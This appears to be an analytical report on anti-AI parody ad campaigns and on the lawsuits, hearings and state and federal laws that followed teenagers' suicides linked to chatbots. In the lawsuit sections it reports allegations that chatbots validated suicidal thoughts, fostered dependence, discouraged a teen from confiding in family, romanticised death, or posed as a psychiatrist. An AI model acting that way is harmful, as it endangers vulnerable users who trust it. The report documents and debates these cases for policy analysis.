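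Nobody has publicly established who paid for the Replacement.AI billboards. Gazetteer SF asked and got no immediate reply. A local television station later reached a man who gave his name as Chase Hardin and said the joke was on humanity. Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* (2025) reported at the end of December that the funder was still unknown. Billboards in Times Square are expensive to rent, so the campaign was probably not the work of a few volunteers. The secrecy is awkward for a campaign that accuses companies of hiding their intentions, and it means the public can't judge whether the funder had a commercial interest.

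It is reasonable to suspect that a company is behind a satirical campaign about AI, because Abby Connect, which sells virtual receptionist services to small businesses, paid for one in San Francisco. Its billboards advertised a fake AI parenting product that promised to "calibrate your children in real time", and their purpose was to promote what the company called responsible AI. Gazetteer SF's *Dear Abby, enough is enough* complained that criticism of AI had become AI advertising, and advised readers to distrust even campaigns that claim to subvert the industry.

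Replacement.AI's website led to a form that helped visitors write to their representatives about "unsafe AI development". Among the recent stunts, this is the clearest attempt to influence policy. Whoever runs the site could easily evaluate it by counting the letters and comparing days with and without news coverage, but no such count has appeared. It is also unclear whether people who were angry about a chatbot romancing children would want to write about AI development in general.

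Confusion with real advertising might help or hurt such a campaign. A passer-by who believes the billboard may become angrier than one who recognizes the parody, and may be more likely to visit the site. But that person now wrongly believes that a company is openly selling such a chatbot, and may feel tricked on learning the truth. Someone who never looks it up will be angry at a company that doesn't exist and that no law can regulate.

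### Darren Cullen's ChatGPT posters

In May 2026 the artist Darren Cullen put posters in London Underground carriages that copied OpenAI's black-and-white style and carried the ChatGPT name and logo. The posters made the company appear to admit that it had built a machine that tells teenagers to kill themselves, and to add that "it might also help them with their homework". Dupré (2026) reports in *Fake OpenAI Ads Appear on Subway* that Cullen wanted to warn people about ChatGPT's use in schools. He posted photographs of the posters online as a London education conference that OpenAI had attended was ending.

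Transport for London, which runs the Underground, replied on X that the "posters are unauthorized flyposting and will be removed". This dull response was probably the best one for the authorities, because journalists have very little to follow up once a poster is removed. Prosecuting Cullen would have given him a court case to talk about, as the Australian police learned.

He had prepared for removal anyway by letting anyone download the poster from his website and print more copies, according to IBTimes UK's *Yes, We Built a Machine That Tells Teenagers to Kill Themselves*. A code on the poster led to Wikipedia's page on deaths linked to chatbots, so readers who doubted the claim could look up the cases.

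BUGA UP could write "cancer" on any cigarette advertisement and be right, because decades of research had shown that smoking causes it. Cullen's poster presented an allegation as a confession. In lawsuits that OpenAI is contesting, families have accused ChatGPT of contributing to teenagers' suicides, which is a narrower claim than the poster's line about building a machine that tells teenagers in general to kill themselves. The line is plainly satire, and a careful description of the lawsuits would not have worked well on a poster.

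Still, a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework every week and has never had a disturbing answer from it has good reason to dismiss Cullen's poster as exaggerated. People who knew methamphetamine users had the same objection to Australia's graphic advertisements about the drug. The poster may persuade mainly adults who don't use chatbots much, which would be enough if Cullen was trying to reach teachers and parents.

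### Harris Alterman and Dave Ross's fake products

The New York comedians Harris Alterman and Dave Ross complained, more mildly, that they couldn't understand the AI advertisements on the subway. Li (2026) reports in *Fake AI ads in the West 4th Street subway station unite commuters* that technology companies bought 15% of the advertising on New York's subways and buses in the first quarter of 2026. In June the two men hung posters for ten imaginary companies. One, for cutlery.ai, read "What if forks were spoons?" Another read "Ziplink is now Froggle".

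Harris Alterman and Dave Ross's fake AI ads on the subway cost about $200 in total, according to Business Insider's *Harris Alterman, Dave Ross Share Story Behind Fake AI Ads on Subway* (2026). Ross said the slogans took half an hour to write. The pair took the posters down as soon as they had filmed them, because they expected transit officials to remove them otherwise. The video had 3 million views within days and 5 million on Instagram by August, with more than 250,000 likes. They made a second video and sold T-shirts.

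In August they showed the posters again, with permission, at a subway newsstand that an artist had turned into an exhibition space in partnership with the transit authority. Visitors could design their own fake advertisement on a tablet. Alterman told Li that a visitor from Palantir, which sells data software to governments and the military, had said everyone there was talking about the posters, and had added, "I don't work on the evil stuff".

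The comedians' ten invented names were realistic enough that one of them, Wireflow, turned out to belong to a real AI company. They had given it the slogan "You pay us, we pay you." The parody did no obvious damage, but a harsher slogan could have, and the company would have had a fair complaint.

*Comedians’ Fake Tech Ads Make Fun of ‘Slop Voice’ in AI Marketing* (Wright, 2026) quotes Alterman's hope that the project would lead to better advertising. Alterman and Ross weren't asking for a law, so it would be unfair to fault the stunt for not producing one. But its popularity is weak evidence of demand for AI regulation. People can laugh at a bad advertisement for a product they use every day, and an Instagram like doesn't show whether the viewer objects to AI, to jargon or to advertising on trains.

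### How many people see a poster

Cullen hasn't said publicly how many posters he put up or how long they lasted, so every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose 20 posters stay up for two days each, 1,000 people a day pass within sight of each one, and a tenth of them read it.

20 posters × 2 days × 1,000 people = 40,000 chances to see a poster

40,000 × 10% = 4,000 readings

Suppose news sites and social media show a photograph of the poster to 500,000 people, and a tenth of them read it too. That is 50,000 readings, more than 12 times as many. The posters would have to stay up for 25 days to match that. The gap must be far larger for Alterman and Ross, since their posters came down after filming and the video had millions of views.

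Passers-by matter more in a campaign as large as BUGA UP's. At its peak, the group altered 50 billboards a week. If each stayed altered for three days, 10,000 people a day passed it, and a tenth of them read it, the billboards were read 150,000 times a week, without any help from newspapers. Chapman described them as arguably the most common anti-smoking message that the average Australian saw, which is believable for Sydney, though perhaps not for the rest of the country. A one-off stunt reaches far fewer passers-by, so very few people learn of it without news coverage.

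Gross rating points allow a comparison with paid campaigns. London has about 9 million people, so the 40,000 chances to see Cullen's poster amount to 0.4 points:

40,000 ÷ 9,000,000 × 100 ≈ 0.4

If Americans accounted for all 5 million views of the comedians' video, it delivered about 1.5 points to the American public. The truth campaign's evaluators reported a 20% lower risk of trying a cigarette with an extra 10,000 points, which is several thousand times as much exposure. The two audiences differ, and a video that a friend has shared probably gets more attention than a commercial, but no plausible adjustment for these differences would make the two figures comparable.

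A stunt is therefore very unlikely to work by persuading the public directly. It could still matter if it reaches a few influential people, such as a journalist looking for a way to write about chatbots in schools, or a head teacher about to sign a contract. If Chapman is right, BUGA UP influenced medical associations in this way.

### Yard signs and other tests

The closest thing to a controlled trial of printed displays comes from American elections. For *The effects of lawn signs on vote outcomes*, Green, Krasno and colleagues (2016) worked with four campaigns to plant signs in randomly chosen voting precincts. Three of the campaigns promoted a candidate, and the fourth attacked a candidate for governor. Across the four experiments, the signs moved the vote by an average of about 1.7 percentage points towards the side that planted them.

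This is a respectable result for a sign with a name on it, and random assignment makes it much more trustworthy than any evidence on parody posters. It shows that a printed display can affect what people do, but the effect is probably an upper limit for a poster stunt. The signs stood in place before a scheduled vote, and voters only had to pick one name over another. Cullen's poster was up briefly and was meant to make commuters worry about something, with no obvious next step.

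Signs may work partly by making a name familiar. If so, people who write on an unknown company's posters may help the company. A defaced Friend advertisement still shows "friend.com", and a commuter may remember the name after forgetting the insult.

Survey experiments are a little more encouraging about the message itself. In the Australian experiment on alcohol sponsorship, counter-advertisements seemed to raise support for regulation, but none of them was a parody that viewers might mistake for a real advertisement.

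Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after poll for any of the recent AI stunts, or sales data good enough to show an effect. The published numbers are views, likes and website entries, which measure attention. Researchers could run an inexpensive experiment that randomly assigns people to see the Replacement.AI billboard, a plain statement of the same complaint, or an unrelated advertisement. They could then ask everyone which AI rules they support, how important the issue is to them compared with others, and whether they thought the advertisement was real.

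Testing the stunts in the field would be harder, because a photograph that goes viral reaches the comparison group too. Campaigners who rent billboards could still choose the cities at random and count letters to legislators from each one. Artists who put up posters illegally are unlikely to keep to a randomised schedule, which would also create a written record that prosecutors could use against them.

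## Chatbot deaths, bereaved parents and the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

By the time Darren Cullen put up his ChatGPT posters, the parents of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, had sued chatbot companies over their sons' deaths and testified to the US Senate. State legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Congress had not passed any chatbot bills by then.

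### The Setzer family and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that a chatbot had pushed him to kill himself. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had also been struggling with his mental health.

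In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the suit, which let most of Garcia's claims go ahead without deciding whether they were true. The two sides settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

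Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid publicity and legal costs, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. It may also have deprived later campaigners of material for advertisements. The truth campaign built commercials from the tobacco industry's own statements, and a trial could have put similar material about chatbots on the public record.

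Character.AI still faced other complaints. Kentucky sued it in January 2026, alleging that its deceptive and addictive design hooked minors. Pennsylvania sued in May over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry.

### The Raine family and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria, filed what their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that the model he used, GPT-4o, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

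In November 2025, OpenAI denied liability in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and cited terms of service that prohibit teenagers from using it without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said it ignored the most damaging facts.

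Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because over several months a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give harmful answers in between. The transcripts should settle much of the dispute, but they can't show what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) submitted them to the court under seal and says the family has chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

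The case has since become part of a larger proceeding. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that California's courts brought together suits from several counties because they raise the same questions. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit among them. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits in July 2026 and that the families' lawyers expected at least 50. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

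The lawsuits against OpenAI depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care, whereas people who sue over a service usually have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families say its design is defective because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The Florida judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI as a product, at least at that early stage, but her view doesn't bind a California court.

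### The Senate hearing and what the companies changed

Garcia and the Raines appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Officials had already started to act. In August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about deaths and psychiatric crises, and Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Searches for AI regulation also rose that month. Shortly before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children.

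OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT at the end of September. In October Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and giving those it judged to be under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Meta banned teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

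The lawsuits, the investigations and the hearing came so close together that nobody can say which of them led the companies to make these changes. No law required the changes, so the companies could reverse them.

The changes did not end the lawsuits either. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* quotes his father, Charbel, as saying that the chatbot made his son believe a character like his was bound to suffer. The family had never worried about ChatGPT, which Mathias had first used for schoolwork, and parents who see no danger have little reason to turn on parental controls.

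### Parents, lawyers and child-safety groups

Bereaved parents were the campaign's most visible advocates. Garcia campaigned for California's chatbot bill and testified in Washington, and bereaved parents attended a Senate committee's vote on a federal bill. They were volunteers in the sense that nobody employed them to lobby, but there were few of them, and no organisation of chatbot victims has grown to anything like MADD's size.

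Lawyers have done much of the organising. Edelson PC is a commercial firm, and such firms usually take a share of any damages. The Social Media Victims Law Center had experience suing social media companies. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, represents the Habibs and had helped file a dozen suits against OpenAI before October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) opened its announcement of the new suits with a quotation from a parent who blamed the loss of a child on OpenAI's freedom to talk to children. Legal complaints also generate publicity because reporters can quote the allegations long before a court rules on them.

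Common Sense Media, a large charity that reviews films, games and apps for parents, lobbies professionally. In 2025 it sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI* (Luscombe, 2026) reports that the charity held a summit on AI and children in October 2026, with speakers including Chelsea Clinton and Vivek Murthy, the former Surgeon General.

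The people JCOTS thanks for helping with its study include representatives of Mothers Against Media Addiction, which campaigns on children's use of technology, Encode, an AI policy group, and two trade associations, one for computer and internet companies and one for video game makers. JCOTS thanks none of the families. The list gives some idea of who talks to legislators' staff. The parents' stories may have prompted legislators to consider chatbots, but professionals on both sides seem to have done much of the work on the details.

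### What the state laws require

New York passed the first law specifically about chatbots in 2025, as part of its state budget. It requires companies that run AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

California's law, SB 243, followed in October 2025. It also applies to companion chatbots, and has four main requirements:

- The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
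- The chatbot must not produce sexually explicit material for users the operator knows are minors.
- Minors must receive a notice that the chatbot isn't human, and a reminder every three hours to take a break.
- The operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how many crisis referrals it made.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Many other states have copied the law's basic provisions but leave enforcement to the attorney general. Colorado's law adds a ban on chatbots giving children points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking.

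Before SB 243 passed, legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their endorsement. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in such laws may cover mainstream chatbots. It also finds phrases such as "reasonable efforts" vague and points out that attorneys general have little time to enforce these laws.

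The laws' focus on companion chatbots is another difficulty. Setzer used an app built around relationships with characters, but Raine and Habib used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. A law that covers only apps marketed as companions would miss ChatGPT, the product named in most of the pending lawsuits. JCOTS argues that lawmakers shouldn't distinguish between companion and general chatbots, because people use general chatbots for companionship too and the risk comes from the same technology.

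A rule that only required crisis referrals might have added very little in the best-known case against OpenAI. By the company's account, ChatGPT had already directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. SB 243 also requires operators to prevent harmful content, which seems more important and harder to enforce. The annual reports will show how often chatbots make referrals, but not whether users called the number.

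### From attention to enforceable duties

Yanovitzky found that news coverage of drunk driving predicted bills and hearings in Congress but not the adoption of state laws. The chatbot campaign has already moved past bills and hearings. Companies in several states now have legal duties they didn't have when Garcia sued, and can be taken to court if they ignore them.

Publicity over the deaths was probably one of several causes of the laws. New York's law and the bill that became SB 243 both predate the Raine lawsuit, so that case can't have started them, although Garcia's could have. Chatbot use was also growing. Once California had passed its law, other states' legislators could copy it, as states had copied their neighbours' drunk-driving laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS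 reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason, so the parents' influence doesn't entirely explain the emphasis on children.

JCOTS describes the count of 16 as bills in some places and as states in others. As with MADD's hundreds of drunk-driving laws, a measure that only requires a notice that a chatbot isn't human counts the same as one that imposes a long list of duties.

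States have also sued chatbot companies without relying on new chatbot laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June over alleged unfair and deceptive trade practices, so nine state courts will consider similar claims.

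An attorney general can accuse a company of deceiving consumers even in a state without a chatbot law. These suits may therefore put more pressure on OpenAI than the new statutes do, but they are at an early stage. The parents' publicity may have contributed to them, though Bernard and Hendrix think the states' large settlement with Meta in August encouraged the attorneys general to take on technology companies.

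### Federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after the parents testified. It would ban companion chatbots for under-18s, require all chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 as parents watched, according to Hawley's press release, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* connects the bill to months of testimony from families.

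Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed teens to self-harm*). As the bill's sponsor, he has an obvious reason to describe his victory that way. But if he is right, none of the 22 senators was willing to take the industry's side in front of the families. Voting for a bill in committee is easier, however, than finding time for it on the Senate floor.

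The House chose a milder approach. On 29 June it passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills that includes rules requiring chatbots to tell minors they aren't human, remind them to take a break after three hours, and offer them crisis resources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), these duties would apply if the company knew a user was a minor or would have found out with reasonable diligence. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce them.

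The KIDS Act would also let states keep stricter protections for minors. This matters to the campaigners because the House took the Act's chatbot rules from a separate bill that would have blocked state laws on the same subjects.

The package was unlikely to pass the Senate, according to *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act pledged to block the package because the House had removed that bill's duty of care. The disagreement that held up the social media bill could therefore also hold up the chatbot rules, even though few members of Congress seem to object to telling children that a chatbot isn't human.

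### Attempts to override state laws

Six months after the executive order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

Congress could override state laws far more securely than a president can. On 4 June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed to block state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Six days later Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*, described an offer from the administration to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people if Congress blocked state AI laws.

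Under the offer, child-safety groups could win the federal law they had wanted for years, but they could lose the state laws they already had and perhaps help to block state rules that have nothing to do with children. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the groups were uncomfortable with the idea and that the White House was divided over how many state laws to override. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, was working with the administration on a plan that would override some of them.

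The dispute was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the previous December. For now, a chatbot company has to comply with whichever state laws apply to it.

### Election spending

The AI industry has also put money into elections, mostly to influence broader AI rules. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants a single national AI policy instead of different state laws. The next month, Meta set up its own committee for state elections and said it would support candidates who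 want parents to be in charge of how children use apps and AI. That position places much more of the responsibility for safety on parents than on the company.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked Bores for his earlier job at Palantir and Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, rather than arguing against AI regulation. The group presumably thought immigration would sway more voters, or that arguing openly against AI rules would lose some. Advertisements like these can't do much to change public opinion about AI, but they can warn other legislators that sponsoring such a law might bring similar attacks.

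The other side has money too. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. One of the first it backed was Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Anthropic is the group's largest known donor and has its own commercial interests in AI. Both campaigns are run by well-funded organisations, not grassroots groups, and neither is mainly about the rules the bereaved parents asked for.

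### Objections to the chatbot rules

In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, Omary and Huddleston (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, make the most direct case against the GUARD Act. They accept that the parents' motives are beyond reproach but doubt that keeping teenagers away from chatbots would prevent suicides. The American suicide rate started to rise around 2000, long before chatbots, and levelled off and fell slightly after 2018. They argue that if chatbots were an important cause, the rate should have risen as more teenagers used them.

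This shows that chatbots aren't driving the national trend, which few of the campaigners need to claim. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose that chatbots contributed to 100 of those deaths:

100 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2%

A change that small would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between years, so researchers couldn't use the national rate to rule out 100 deaths or to confirm that a new law had prevented them.

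Omary and Huddleston's argument about lost benefits is stronger. Roughly half of Americans with a diagnosable mental health condition never seek professional help, and a chatbot may be the only support some of them have. They cite a survey of over 1,000 adolescents and young adults in which 13% had used a chatbot for mental health support, more than 90% of whom found it helpful. In a study of about 1,000 users of Replika, a companion app, 30 said without being asked that it had saved them from suicide.

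Nobody can verify those 30 accounts, and people who still use an app are more likely to think well of it. But the accounts do point to a real problem, which is that a death can lead to a lawsuit and a Senate hearing, while a teenager who felt better after talking to a chatbot makes no news. A legislator who hears only from bereaved families will underestimate the benefits a ban would take away. Omary and Huddleston go too far when they suggest that there may be dozens of good outcomes for every suicide or psychotic episode, since they have no data on the ratio.

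They also predict that heavy fines would make companies avoid the subject of suicide and just hand out a hotline number. They write that abrupt referrals can make people feel ashamed and stop talking, so trust has to come first. This is a good objection to any law that measures safety by the number of referrals. The families' complaint is nearly the opposite, that ChatGPT built too much trust and then used it badly. A well-designed chatbot would have to keep a distressed teenager talking without encouraging dependence, and no legislature has worked out how to require that by law.

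ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) is less hostile to regulation. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, supports the crisis protocols in SB 243 and similar laws. It objects to bans for minors, time limits, and a legal duty to prevent harm. It considers this duty so vague that companies would remove useful material on suicide or eating disorders to avoid being sued. It cites the KIDS Act as an example, but the House had removed the duty of care before passing the bill.

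ITIF also wants laws to separate companions from general assistants, so that a shop's customer service chatbot doesn't have to follow rules about emotional dependence. JCOTS wants to exempt products shown to be safe, and those that can't hold long conversations or remember earlier ones. That would still exempt the shop's chatbot, but the rules would apply to ChatGPT when someone uses it as a confidant.

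Age checks divide the two sides most. A birth date is easy to fake. Identity documents are more reliable, but adults who show them lose their anonymity, and some adults don't have one. ITIF prefers a setting on the child's device that a parent would switch on once and every app would have to follow. Omary and Huddleston write that the GUARD Act would require every American to prove their age before using a chatbot, whereas JCOTS and ITIF describe the requirement as applying to companion chatbots. Civil liberties and privacy groups have also called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI companions*. In Australia, most under-16s got round the age limit for social media or were never asked their age, which suggests that a chatbot ban for minors could also be easy to evade.

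The law is less settled than Omary and Huddleston suggest when they call such laws "almost certainly unconstitutional". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornographic websites, while some courts have struck down broader limits on minors' access to online platforms. Rules about a product's design, or notices that state plain facts, may be easier to defend, so SB 243's notices and break reminders may have a better chance in court than a ban.

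Omary and Huddleston also compare the concern about chatbots to earlier panics over comic books, rock music and video games, which all turned out to be mostly harmless. Someone could as easily compare it to the concern about cigarettes and drunk driving, where the campaigners were right, so the comparison doesn't help to decide whether chatbots are harmful.

Supporters of regulation mainly argue that waiting could do harm. JCOTS admits that there is little evidence that chatbots cause emotional harm across the population, but recommends legislation anyway because social media companies mostly failed to keep voluntary promises and held the data that researchers needed. A law that requires companies to report incidents would produce some of the missing evidence. The argument against waiting is a good one for reporting duties and crisis protocols, which burden users very little, but a much weaker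 one for banning teenagers from a product that some of them say helps.

Both sides want parents to have more control, but they disagree about who should have to act. ITIF would give parents tools that are easy to find and adjust. JCOTS would start every minor's account on the strictest settings and let parents loosen them. The JCOTS defaults would have applied to a family like the Habibs, who thought their son was safe, without anyone having to suspect a problem.

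## Whether concern about chatbots extends to wider AI safety rules

A company could fully comply with California's chatbot law, which requires crisis referrals and break reminders, and still train a dangerous model without letting outsiders test it. Frontier AI rules are meant to deal with that problem. The bereaved parents' campaigns have mostly helped to produce chatbot rules, and there are two plausible views of how this affects demand for frontier AI rules.

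Concern about chatbots may lead people to support wider AI safety rules. Someone who reads about a teenager's death may conclude that AI companies release products before they understand them, and want stricter rules for all of the companies' work. But a narrow law may also satisfy the demand, because a reader who wanted children protected may stop thinking about AI after hearing that the state has passed a chatbot law.

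Both could happen to the same person in that order. The hypotheses differ in what they predict will happen to support for frontier AI rules, and to the salience of those rules, after a chatbot law passes. Demand for frontier rules could also come mainly from another source, such as fear of losing a job, in which case the chatbot deaths matter less than either hypothesis implies.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, hope for the first outcome. They suggest that pressure over suicides could lead legislators to require safety tests before a model's release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they admit that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age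 limits for chatbots. The GUARD Act is largely an age limit, and notices and break reminders aren't much closer to safety testing.

The second hypothesis could also hold without any voter feeling satisfied. The White House has proposed trading online safety laws for a block on state AI laws, which would use the popular rules to remove the less popular ones.

### A test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would move Americans to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people took an online survey with 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each participant saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages. On each screen, they picked the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least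 likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest on average, children second and extinction last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth. The three messages about children got similar scores, so the theme seems to work fairly well whatever the wording. In accompanying focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

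Jobs scored high, and focus group participants cared a great deal about their work. But they rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore win this kind of contest without leading to many petitions.

A more important limit of the method is that participants must pick a worst message as well as a best one, so some theme must finish last even if all six are persuasive. The ranking would look the same whether every message doubled the number of people willing to sign a petition or none had any effect. The survey also didn't measure whether support for any policy changed, and it didn't distinguish chatbot rules from rules for frontier AI.

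Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, and another works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. This makes the poor score for extinction a little more believable, since that risk brought them to the subject. But their background is more of a reason to be cautious about their claim that campaigns on everyday harms are "necessary" for rules on frontier AI, a claim the message test doesn't address.

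### Searches for "AI regulation"

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase relative to its peak. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped on three occasions between August 2021 and September 2025: after the suicide of a Belgian man in 2023, when Setzer's mother sued in October 2024, and when the Raines sued in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, even when hundreds of experts signed a statement in May 2023 that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide".

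This is the most direct sign that stories about chatbot deaths can make people think about regulating AI, but it is only one event. The first two jumps came with no comparable rise in searches for regulation, so if suicide stories cause such searches, they don't do so reliably. Other events that August, including the letter from 44 attorneys general and the launch of the industry's election fund, could also have led people to look up AI regulation.

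The searches don't show what people wanted, since someone who types "AI regulation" may support it, oppose it or be researching it for school. Because the stories were about chatbots, many searchers were presumably looking for chatbot rules. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political activity.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best experiment on how worries about AI affect each other tested influence in the opposite direction, from extinction risk to present harms. Critics of extinction warnings had long argued that they distract the public from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming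 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the participants lived in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. People in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

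The two worries don't seem to compete for a fixed amount of attention, which removes one reason to expect that stories about chatbots would reduce concern about frontier models. But this doesn't show that concern spreads. For that, a story about a present harm would have to increase support for rules on the most capable models. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about the most capable models reduce concern about present harms, so their result doesn't settle the question. It is much easier for someone who believes AI might end humanity to accept that it also discriminates than for someone who believes a chatbot harmed a teenager to accept that AI might cause extinction.

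Their main results also measure worry rather than support for particular laws. The headlines on present harms were about bias and misinformation, which are less upsetting than a child's death.

### Focus groups on frontier AI rules

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) addresses the question more directly, but its methods are weaker. In July and August 2026, the opinion research firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. The summary doesn't name a client, but the research was plainly meant to find a persuasive case for regulation.

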